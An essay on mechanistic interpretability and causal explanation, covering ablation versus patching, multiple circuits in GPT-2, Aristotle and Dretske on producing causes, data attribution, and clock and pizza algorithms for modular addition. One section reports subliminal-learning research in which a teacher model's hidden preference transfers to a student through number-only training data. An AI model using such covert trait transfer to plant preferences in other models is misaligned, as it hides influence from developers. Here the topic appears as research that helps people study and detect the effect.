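Neither number limits the other. Suppose there are only two parts, and each adds 1 on prompt A and −½ on prompt B. The score is 2 on A and −1 on B. In the run on B, patching either part raises the score to ½ and changes the answer. Ablating either part raises the score only to −½, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who only patches would think that each part can decide the answer, while one who only ablates would think that neither matters much.

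Conversely, if a part adds −1 to the score on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score by 1.

In this model, ablation measures how much a part contributes to the unaltered run, and each of the two parts supplied half of the −1. Patching measures how much a part contributes to the difference between the two runs. A part that adds the same amount on both prompts helps to produce both outputs, but can't explain why they differ. The choice of experiment therefore depends on whether we are asking why the model wrote "Mary" or why it wrote "Mary" on this prompt and "John" on that one. The paper that identified the "Mary" circuit replaced parts with their averages. This is closer to patching, since it compares this prompt with a typical one.

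Real networks fit the model only roughly, because their parts affect one another. For example, removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP layer after it. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and compared 39 ablations. The stronger this interaction was, the less accurately the simple model tended to predict the result (rank correlation −0.83). The work is a preprint, and results from an artificial task are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a network like GPT-2.

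### Is there one set of parts to find?

Even an experiment that uses only natural routes may not single out one set of parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of standards. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to try every candidate.

Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", meaning it output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each did this perfectly on their own. They also took two algorithms for the task and looked for parts of the network that matched their steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second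 without the first. A match required that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons have the same effect on the answer, a standard from the theory of causal abstraction. The researchers found 159 perfect matches in all, including some for each algorithm.

These explanations compete because they give different accounts of the steps between the same inputs and outputs. But the unaltered run is unambiguous, since every neuron had one value and we know every connection. The tests don't determine which neurons count as producing the output or how to describe what they did.

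Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help us predict or control the network. Having 85 working circuits may be no problem for someone who wants to control the network, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what produced a particular answer, because a circuit may be able to produce that answer without having done so.

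### Twenty circuits for "Mary"

Chen and colleagues report something similar in GPT-2. Their two subnetworks for the "Mary" task share 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that either uses. They then ran twenty such searches, which produced subnetworks that chose the right name 99.6% of the time on average. Only 11 connections appeared in all twenty subnetworks. On other tasks, such as grammatical agreement and completing code documentation, pairs of good subnetworks overlapped by 5% to 11%.

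Eleven connections appear in all twenty subnetworks. Each subnetwork uses only about 3% of the network's connections, so we would expect no connection to appear in all twenty if the searches had selected them at random. These 11 connections alone select the right name more than 90% of the time. The smallest subnetwork has just three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. By itself, it selects the right name 86.7% of the time.

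Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not individually essential. The full network was still right at least 99.8% of the time after they removed any one of the three, but only about 31% of the time after they removed any two. When they treated prompts with Mary first and prompts with John first as separate tasks, they found good subnetworks for each that used none of the three connections.

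The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, "already present and active during standard model operation". The subnetworks were certainly active in the sense that nearly every connection carries something in every run. But the experiment doesn't show that each subnetwork did the task in the unaltered run, because the researchers tested each one with all other connections set to zero. A pure backup, like A2 in the toy backup network, would also pass that test.

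The three-connection subnetwork may be an extreme case. Head 7 in layer 10 suppresses copying, and in the full network it lowers the score of "Mary". In the subnetwork it receives no input that would direct its attention, so it presumably attends to all positions equally. Because "John" occurs twice, the head would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the subnetwork gets the right answer from a head that lowers that answer's score in the full network. This is only an inference from what the head does elsewhere, but researchers could check it by looking at where the isolated head attends.

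The effect of removing two connections is also hard to interpret. The three connections form a chain, so cutting one blocks the whole chain. The further damage from a second cut must come from other routes that use the same connections, or from other parts reacting to inputs they don't normally receive.

Chen and colleagues also removed each of the two large subnetworks in turn, keeping everything else. The network then chose the right name about 46% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. So the output depends on each subnetwork as a whole, although the search favoured subnetworks with this property. The result casts doubt on the idea that the two mechanisms work independently, because removing the first subnetwork leaves all of the second except the 96 shared connections, yet the network can no longer do the task.

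A better test would compare the values each connection carries in the isolated subnetwork with those it carries in the full network. If the values match, the subnetwork probably does the same thing in both. Otherwise, the subnetwork's score shows only what it can do in isolation.

Stricter tests also leave fewer candidates. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, edge pruning, with two different goals. When circuits only had to get the task right, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar two overlapped by 34%. Some of the variety therefore comes from weak tests, but the circuits still differed substantially under the stricter one.

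They also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the model's preference for a name is a sum of many small contributions, those contributions have a vast number of subsets, and very different subsets can have nearly the same total. This seems a good reason to doubt that any small circuit is uniquely right. But the unaltered network adds up all the contributions. If the sum account is right, a great many parts helped to produce "Mary", most of them only slightly, and a small circuit is one way of summarising what they did.

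### Matching claims to evidence

Standards for judging such claims are still developing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) starts from Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which ranks causal questions by the evidence they require. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

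| Evidence | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go with refusing? | We can predict refusals from this layer | Whether the layer helps to bring refusals about |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the effect carries over to new attacks |
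| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe evidence from a lower level in the language of a higher one. They place circuit discovery on the middle level. If removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour, we know the effect of that removal on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. Chen and colleagues' subnetworks illustrate this well.

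They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic about individual components, because we can rerun the same prompt with one value changed, but it is more convincing about concepts. To find out what a model would have done if it had represented a request as harmless, we have to know which activations to change. Even if a change has the expected effect, it may have worked through a dormant direction.

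Joshi and colleagues compare choosing an experiment to telling two iron filings apart when only one is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them doesn't help, but a magnet does. Evidence often narrows the possibilities to a group that the available tests can't separate, and a new kind of test may split it.

Simple observation can help test claims about which parts produced an output, and it distinguishes the redundant toy network from the backup one. But the "keys" feature in GPT-2 small showed that observation isn't enough by itself. To support the claim that a part produced an output, researchers need a record of its activity in the unaltered run and evidence that later parts used the value it had then. An experiment can supply that evidence by changing the part while holding possible backups at their recorded values. If two parts are redundant, the experiment has to change them together.

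## What is the producing cause in a network that has no separate producer?

Even a record of the value of every head and neuron in the run where GPT-2 small answered "Mary" would not settle what produced the answer. The answer also needed a prompt, a chip to run the network, and a set of weights that training had fixed long before anyone typed the prompt. None of these is as clearly the producer of the answer as a sculptor is of a statue.

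### Neither a statue nor an animal

In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle says that some things have a source of change within themselves. Animals and plants do, but a bed or a coat doesn't have one just by being a bed or a coat. He reports Antiphon's example that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, you would get more wood, not another bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Natural Philosophy* explains that a thing's nature is enough to bring about its natural changes once circumstances allow. Other changes require both an active power outside the thing, such as a sculptor's skill, and a capacity in the thing to undergo the change, such as bronze's ability to take a shape.

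A trained network is partly like the bed. Engineers chose the number of layers in GPT-2 small and wrote the program that trained it. But nobody wrote its procedure for finding the right name, so in this respect it is more like a plant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Unlike a plant, a finished network does nothing until someone runs it. The optimiser, the program that adjusted the weights during training, plays no part when the network answers a question.

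Aristotle also says that a cause that is actually at work lasts only as long as its effect is coming about. A builder is building only while a house is being built, and afterwards the builder and the house can each exist without the other. By this standard, the optimiser was at work on the weights only until they stopped changing. The answer "Mary" came about later, so whatever was at work on it must have been present in the run.

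### What acts during a run?

Fred Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause helps to sort the candidates. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) writes that moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has this effect and not some other. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) illustrates the same distinction with a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. The thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine because somebody connected it that way.

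These examples differ slightly, because the programming is a condition that still holds when the mouse moves, while connecting the thermostat was an event that ended long ago. In a network, the weights are like the programming, and training is like connecting the thermostat. It is clearer to call the weights a standing condition and to keep "structuring cause" for the training that produced them.

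The prompt is the obvious trigger. Swapping the names in the sentence about Mary and John changes the answer. Aristotle counts an adviser as a source of change, and someone who types a prompt is in a similar position. But the prompt alone doesn't determine how the network gets from the sentence to the name.

The activations arise between the network's input and its output, during the run, as Aristotle's remark about timing requires. Each one results from earlier values and helps determine later ones. They correspond to the changes inside the thermostat after the temperature falls and before the heater turns on.

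The weights are harder to classify. Take a network with one weight, w, whose output is w × x. If w is 3 and the input x is 2, the output is 6, and setting either w or x to zero makes it 0. We therefore can't use ablation to distinguish the trigger from the standing condition. We also can't say how much of the 6 is due to each, just as we can't say how much of a field's area is due to its length. The arrows in an attribution graph have the same problem, since each is an activation multiplied by the strength of a connection.

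The weight is different because it was 3 before the run and is still 3 afterwards. If the output was 3 yesterday because x was 1, the change in x explains today's 6. But suppose x was 2 on both days and someone retrained the network overnight, raising w from 1.5 to 3. Then the change in the weight explains the difference. So the weights are background conditions only when we compare runs of the same network.

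Attention makes the distinction between weights and activations even less clear. The proportions in which an attention head combines information from different positions multiply other values, as weights do, but they are activations and change from prompt to prompt.

The chip does all the physical work, but it would do the same kind of work for any other network. GPT-2 small would almost always give the same answer on a different chip, so the hardware is a standing condition when we ask why the model wrote "Mary" and not "John". The hardware can become a trigger when it fails. For example, if a faulty memory cell alters one value and the answer changes, the fault explains the change.

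Finally, the tokens that the model has already written affect what it writes next, because the program that picks each token from the network's probabilities adds it to the text and runs the network again. If that program picked randomly between "Mary" and "John" in proportion to their probabilities, then given GPT-2 small's average preference for "Mary", it would choose "John" about once in 36 runs. In that run, the network's activations would explain why "John" was unlikely, but only the random draw would explain why it was chosen.

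Each token the program picks becomes part of the input for the next run, so by the end of a long answer the model may have written most of the text it is processing. This is closer to Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself than to an inner source of change. The doctor can cure because he knows medicine, and he just happens to be the patient too. Similarly, the earlier tokens are further triggers that the model happens to have helped supply. If a user had typed the same tokens in the same positions, the activations would have been the same.

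So the best candidate for the producing cause of an output is the series of activations that the prompt sets off. The weights and the hardware are the conditions under which that series occurs. Nothing separate has to drive each step, just as nobody has to push each domino in a row after the first has fallen.

### Can a mathematical function cause anything?

A more basic objection to looking for causes in a network is that a mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs and can't make anything happen. Addition takes 36 and 59 to 95, but it doesn't make a calculator display 95. If a network is a function, its parts don't seem able to produce anything either. Aristotle notes that we can define numbers, lines and figures without mentioning motion, but we can't define flesh and bone that way.

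Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to invite this objection. They describe networks as mathematical objects, "inherently abstract rather than physical systems", but later in the same paper they require mechanistic explanations to be ontic, which they say means consisting of "real, physical entities". Taken literally, the two statements imply that an explanation citing a network's parts could never be ontic, because those parts would be abstract too.

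On Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states according to a rule. The rule depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of, so the beads of an abacus and the voltages in a calculator can both follow the rule for addition. The beads or voltages cause the result, and the mathematical function describes what they do. For example, the stored charges that stand for 59, rather than the number itself, help cause a calculator to display 95.

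Aristotle uses a snub nose as an example of something partly mathematical and partly physical. We can define "curved" without mentioning any material, but "snub" means curved in the way a nose is. A running network is likewise a mathematical structure in a particular machine. During a run, the value of an attention head is also a state of the machine's memory, and patching the head overwrites that memory. If "the network" means the running program, an explanation in terms of its components can meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement.

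The objection also leaves out the difference between a function and the procedure that computes it, which matters even in mathematics. The lookup table and the adder compute the same function for numbers up to 99, so if a system were only its function, there would be no difference between them to discover. A network is at least a particular sequence of operations, which a machine carries out one after another when the network runs.

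A network's components are still unlike the parts of a clock. The same circuits on a chip may compute one attention head and then the next, and tomorrow different circuits may compute both. A component is head 7 in layer 10 because of its place in the sequence of operations and the weights it uses, not its location on the chip. Hall's idea that a connected series of intermediate causes leads from cause to effect can still hold, since each step leaves its result in memory for later steps to read.

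On Woodward's theory, an activation is a cause of a network's output because changing the activation changes the output. This answers the worry that the voltages fully explain the output, so the activations have no effect. Ludwig describes the same worry about people. If events in the nervous system fully explain why my arm moved, my intention to turn on the computer seems to have had no effect. In a network, the activation is often a better cause to name than the voltages, because a different chip may realise the same activation with different voltages and still give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences.

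### Is training the missing producer?

Training normally proceeds by gradient descent. The optimiser measures the network's error, or loss, on a batch of examples and works out how a small change in each weight would affect it. It then changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each weight. Training used the gradient to update the weights over many batches, and this produced GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, although nobody had specified them.

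Training is a cause of the answer "Mary" in Hall's sense of production, because a connected series of events leads from the training examples to the weights, and from the weights to the activations and the answer. But the same training is also a cause of every other answer GPT-2 small gives, so it can't by itself explain why the model writes "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues for studying how models train. Europeans once believed that a bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. People realised that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird only once they understood how cuckoos evolved. Saphra thinks researchers who study only a finished model risk inventing similar stories. Some of the model's structure may be left over from an earlier stage of training,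 like the human tailbone, and some may be a side effect that was never useful.

In one of Saphra's examples, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar internal representations in some language models. This could mean that the model groups words into phrases, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra finds the first reading more plausible for some models because they learn relations between nearby words early, and later learn longer-distance relations more easily when these build on familiar short phrases.

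Here the training history is evidence about how the finished model works, but it isn't part of the model's working. If no later part of the model uses a structure, that structure didn't help produce the output, and the history explains only why it is there. Researchers can look for such leftovers by ablating candidates. But backups can hide a part's importance, and Saphra points out that interventions may put a model in conditions it can't handle, so evidence from training can help. She also accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that people knew eyes were for seeing long before anyone understood evolution.

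Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, go further in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). They say that asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input has some use, for instance to companies that must account for their products, but is "fundamentally limited" as science. They prefer to ask why the model developed the behaviour. An account of the training process applies to every model it produces, whereas a circuit found in GPT-2 small may not exist in a copy trained from a different random starting point.

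That is a good reason to study training if we want general theories, but it doesn't show that the question about a single output is less legitimate, or that an account of training answers it. A theory of how mountains form may be more general than an account of one rockfall, but someone who wants to know why that rockfall happened still needs the account of it.

### A taste for wolves, learned from numbers

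A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, on an effect they called subliminal learning, makes the relation between training and output easier to see. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats, for example by adding an instruction to its prompt. They then ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences, and train a second model, the student, on its replies. When they ask the student about animals, it often shows the teacher's preference.

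In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher produced 10,000 replies, and the researchers discarded any that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. How often it did so afterwards depended heavily on the system prompt, an instruction at the start of the text that told the model it was either Qwen or ChatGPT.

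| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT | None | 13.0% |

The last three rows come from students with the same training. In Dretske's terms, the training on numbers was the structuring cause of their preference for wolves, and the test prompt was the triggering cause. If we know only how a student was trained, we can't tell whether it will mention wolves 95.7% of the time or 0.7%.

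The researchers could also see where in the text the training took effect. They had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, so they could switch the additions on for some words and off for others. In students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, switching the additions on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little.

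Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced how a behaviour passes from teacher to student. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student's activations had shifted in nearly the same direction. The researchers ran the student again but replaced its value in this direction with the original model's value, and more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. They also removed the direction from the teacher while it was generating numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the behaviour.

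A record of the student's run might reveal a direction that pushes the answer towards an animal, but not that the direction came from another model's instructions. Reading the training numbers wouldn't reveal this either, since they mention no animals. The student's training history explains how the direction got into its weights, but we still need the record of the run to see whether the direction was active and affected the answer.

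It is not yet clear how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with medium-sized LoRA additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA additions. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's training service, whose method isn't public. The effect also appears mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. Blank and colleagues say this is because different models represent the same concept in different directions.

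### From an answer back to the training data

Researchers in training-data attribution try to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of this work. How well a method explains behaviour depends largely on what it measures.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) gave nine language models further training on a collection of texts called FakeWiki, asked them questions about it, and tried to identify the document that best supported each answer. The collection included decoys on the same topic that lacked the crucial facts. The best existing method based on searching the texts placed the right document among its top ten 37.3% of the time. Their method raised this to 52.2% and did better in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type.

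A document that supports an answer may not be the one the model learned it from. If two documents contain the same fact, either may have been enough for the model to learn it, just as either rock was enough to break Suzy and Billy's bottle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own method, which finds training texts whose representations resemble the output's but doesn't estimate what would have happened if a text had been missing.

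The classical way to estimate that is an influence function. It approximates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on the training example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the test example)

H⁻¹ adjusts one of the two lists of numbers, and the ᵀ means we then multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. H describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for any large model.

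Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this idea to attention heads instead of single answers. They replaced the loss on the test example with a measure of how well a head performs its function, and counted only the head's own weights. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by making B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text.

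They then checked the estimates by retraining four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, while repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as computer code or strings of nonsense. They also wrote programs to generate text with similar patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the heads' scores by roughly 10% to 16% by the end of the training period they studied.

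But the heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential examples. Their scores still rose noticeably when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples during part of training. So the influential examples affected when the heads formed, but apparently not whether they did. The backup problem therefore applies to training data too, since an example may have helped to produce a head even though the finished model would have had a similar head without it. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the eventual formation of the heads is a collective property of the training data.

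Researchers therefore have to decide what to hold fixed. Biderman and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate what would usually happen if one shuffled the data and trained again from methods that estimate how each example affected one particular model. Later examples tend to have more influence, so an example's importance in one training run may not match its average importance across many. To trace the history of one model's answer, we need to know what happened in the run that produced that model.

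### Gradient descent and natural selection

Saphra's comparison with evolution raises the question of whether gradient descent explains a network's traits the way natural selection explains an animal's. Philosophers disagree about how much natural selection explains. In 1984, Elliott Sober compared it to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can, which depends on how that child learned. Sober argued that selection likewise explains why a population consists of animals with a trait, but not why any one animal has it.

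Karen Neander replied that selection also affects which new variations are likely to arise. Once light-sensitive cells have spread through a population, there are many more animals in which a better eye could appear. In her view, selection over many generations helps to explain why later animals have eyes at all.

Gradient descent avoids much of this dispute because it resembles teaching more than admission. It changes a single network step by step, so even on Sober's view it can explain why that network has a trait. Developers also do something like admission when they train several versions of a model and release the best one. Their choice explains why the public has a model with certain abilities, but not how that model got them.

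Gradient descent can produce a trait that wasn't useful. Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by size. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, in subliminal learning, the optimiser rewarded the student for predicting numbers, and the preference for wolves was a side effect of the changes that improved its predictions.

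We can often explain how a network produced an output without knowing any of this history. Ludwig makes the same objection to Dretske's account of human action. Even if we were convinced someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain their actions by their reasons. The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve circuit is a rough equivalent among networks. Tracing its activations could explain how it detects a curve, even though training did not shape its weights. To explain why the weights have their values, we would have to mention the researchers for the copy and gradient descent for the original.

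Aristotle advises matching particular effects to particular causes and general effects to general ones, such as this statue to this sculptor, and statues to sculptors. A single answer of "wolf" has its particular causes in that run's prompt and activations, while the student's general tendency to answer "wolf" to such prompts comes from its training. "Why did the model say 'wolf'?" could be about either, so it helps to ask what the alternative was. If the same student gave another answer when the system prompt called it Qwen, the prompt and the resulting activations explain the difference. If the original model gave another answer to the same prompt, the difference comes from the teacher's numbers, which affected the student's answer through its activations.

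## Can a formal description explain without naming the parts?

The lookup table and the adder compute the same function by different algorithms. A formal description can also be a mathematical law or limit, which may hold for every network of a given kind, however its parts are arranged.

The function a network computes explains little on its own, because any correct method would give the same answers. The philosophical case for leaving out the parts is stronger when a description does more than list the right answers.

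### Flasks, genes and fluids

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in *Program Explanation* (1990), consider a sealed flask that cracks as the water in it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break it. If that molecule had missed, another would have broken the glass, because plenty of molecules in boiling water move fast enough. On their account, the temperature "programs for" the breaking without itself breaking the glass, much as a computer program ensures a result while the hardware produces it.

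The other molecules are backups, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. We couldn't learn from a list of the heads that copied "Mary" that the model would still have written "Mary" without some of them. The rule that the model outputs the name occurring only once does suggest this, so it gives us information that the list doesn't. Jackson and Pettit would agree that the rule didn't produce the answer, but they would still count it as part of a good explanation.

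Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, who are sympathetic to mechanistic explanation, argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013) that biologists often leave out what parts are made of in order to show how they are connected. In one pattern they discuss, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. Since the product of Y takes time to build up, Z responds only to a lasting signal to X. Any three things connected like this would behave similarly, whatever they were made of. But the pattern still has a place for each part, so their argument supports saying less about the parts, not omitting them.

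Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Physicists can reproduce the flow of a real fluid such as water with a crude model in which identical particles hop between points on a grid and collide, though water is nothing like this. Batterman and Rice argue that we explain the flow by showing that most of the details don't matter, not by pointing to a resemblance between the model and the fluid. Any system with a few general features, such as local interactions and conserved momentum, will flow in the same way on a large scale.

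Mechanists reply that a step-by-step account of what a system does is a sketch of a mechanism, as Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011. On their view, the sketch is a partial explanation, and it becomes a full one when someone specifies the parts that carry out the steps.

This reply is plausible for algorithms. "Drop the repeated name and output the other" is a claim about what happens between the prompt and the answer, and we can name the attention heads that carry out each step, as Kaplan and Craver's mapping rule requires. The reply is less convincing against Batterman and Rice, because describing one fluid's molecules in more detail doesn't help explain why fluids made of different molecules flow alike.

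### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 gives 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers trained on this task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They found that the network's scores for the possible answers roughly follow a formula. For inputs a and b and modulus p,

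score of answer c = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A frequency k means that the numbers from 0 to p go around a circle k times. With p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and a single frequency, k = 1, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The right answer always scores 1, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. With a larger modulus, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the answers on either side, which score 0.99 when p is 59 and k is 1. Adding other frequencies helps because their waves all peak together only at the right answer.

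This formula describes the outputs, but a network can compute them in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms. In the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found earlier, the network places each input at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. With five numbers, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their sum is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 2. To add angles, the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which it can do with its attention heads.

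The "pizza" algorithm begins with the same circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction identifies a slice that corresponds to the answer. For 3 and 4 the midpoint is at 252°, and doubling this gives 504° again. The closer the midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the signal, so the scores have an extra factor:

pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × clock score

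The two methods therefore give the same answer, but not equally strongly. The table shows three sums that give 2 when p is 5 and k is 1.

| Sum | Clock score of 2 | Pizza score of 2 | Pizza lead over next-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

If p is even, some pairs of numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a twelve-hour clock. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm can't compute the answer for those pairs if it has only that frequency.

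### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention was fixed and uniform, both with p = 59. They measured how a slight change in each input's vector would affect the scores. Changing either input should have the same effect if the network averages them, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

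They then kept only one circle in each network's input vectors. The network with fixed attention now failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

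These differences are hard to see in the full network because it uses several circles at once. The pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. The three circles have frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, and their weak spots are in different places. On the frequency 17 circle, numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other, and the extra factor is only 0.03. For the same pairs, the factor is 0.53 on the frequency 3 circle and 0.34 on the frequency 44 circle. Those two circles have their weak spots at differences of 10 and 2, respectively.

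The pizza formula with its three frequencies explains, without naming a neuron, why these errors occur when only one circle is left and why the full network mostly avoids them. This counts against the claim that only the parts can explain a network's mistakes. But the researchers had to look inside the network to find the frequencies, and another network might have learned different ones.

Other questions can't be answered without knowing the parts. To predict which sums would go wrong if someone deleted ten neurons, we would have to know which circles those neurons served. The pizza network's input vectors contain three further circles, whose weak spots are elsewhere. The full network hardly uses these circles, and by themselves they give the right answer only 16.7% of the time, but someone who read the algorithm off the input vectors might think that the network uses them to correct its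 errors. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they are left over from an earlier stage of training.

### One algorithm behind both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one abstract algorithm. By 2023, modular addition had seemed to count against general explanations, because small changes to a network could change its algorithm.

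Their algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves many candidates, but only 10 fits both. In a network, neurons with the same frequency favour a group of answers that includes the right one. The group differs for each frequency, and only the right answer is in all of them. These groups have blurred edges, unlike those in the theorem, and the frequencies don't have to divide the modulus.

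McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers and many settings. In networks without attention, they replaced the activity of every neuron with idealised waves, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Transformers were more complicated, because neurons in their later layers often combined several kinds of wave.

They also proved something closer to a law. Suppose a network's scores follow the clock formula with m randomly chosen frequencies. Then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm as long as

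m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 5,900. When n becomes a hundred times larger, the network needs only four more frequencies. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention alike, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as this would lead us to expect.

This is the best case here for an explanation that leaves out the parts. We can explain why such different networks all work with only a few frequencies by showing that a few are enough however a network combines its inputs. Tracing the neurons of one network wouldn't explain what all the networks have in common. Researchers did have to check that real neurons behave like the waves in the proof, but that check is evidence that the proof applies to real networks and isn't part of the proof itself.

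The law also doesn't explain why the number of frequencies depends on the network's architecture. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learn about n/2 frequencies, far more than they need. Adding either a second layer or trainable input vectors makes the number drop sharply, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Their proof shows that a network with few frequencies can work well, but not why training arrives at one.

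Whether clocks and pizzas use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include, which a label such as "the network's algorithm" can leave unclear. The abstract algorithm explains how both get the right answer. But it omits the factor that depends on a − b, so we need the pizza algorithm to explain why one circle of a pizza fails on opposite pairs.

### Changing a step in the algorithm

An algorithm that gives the right answers may not be the one the network uses, and *causal abstraction* is a way to test whether it is. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where researchers look for a few large-scale variables that summarise many small ones. The aim is to avoid what the paper calls "just-so" stories, explanations that have nothing to do with the model's internal workings.

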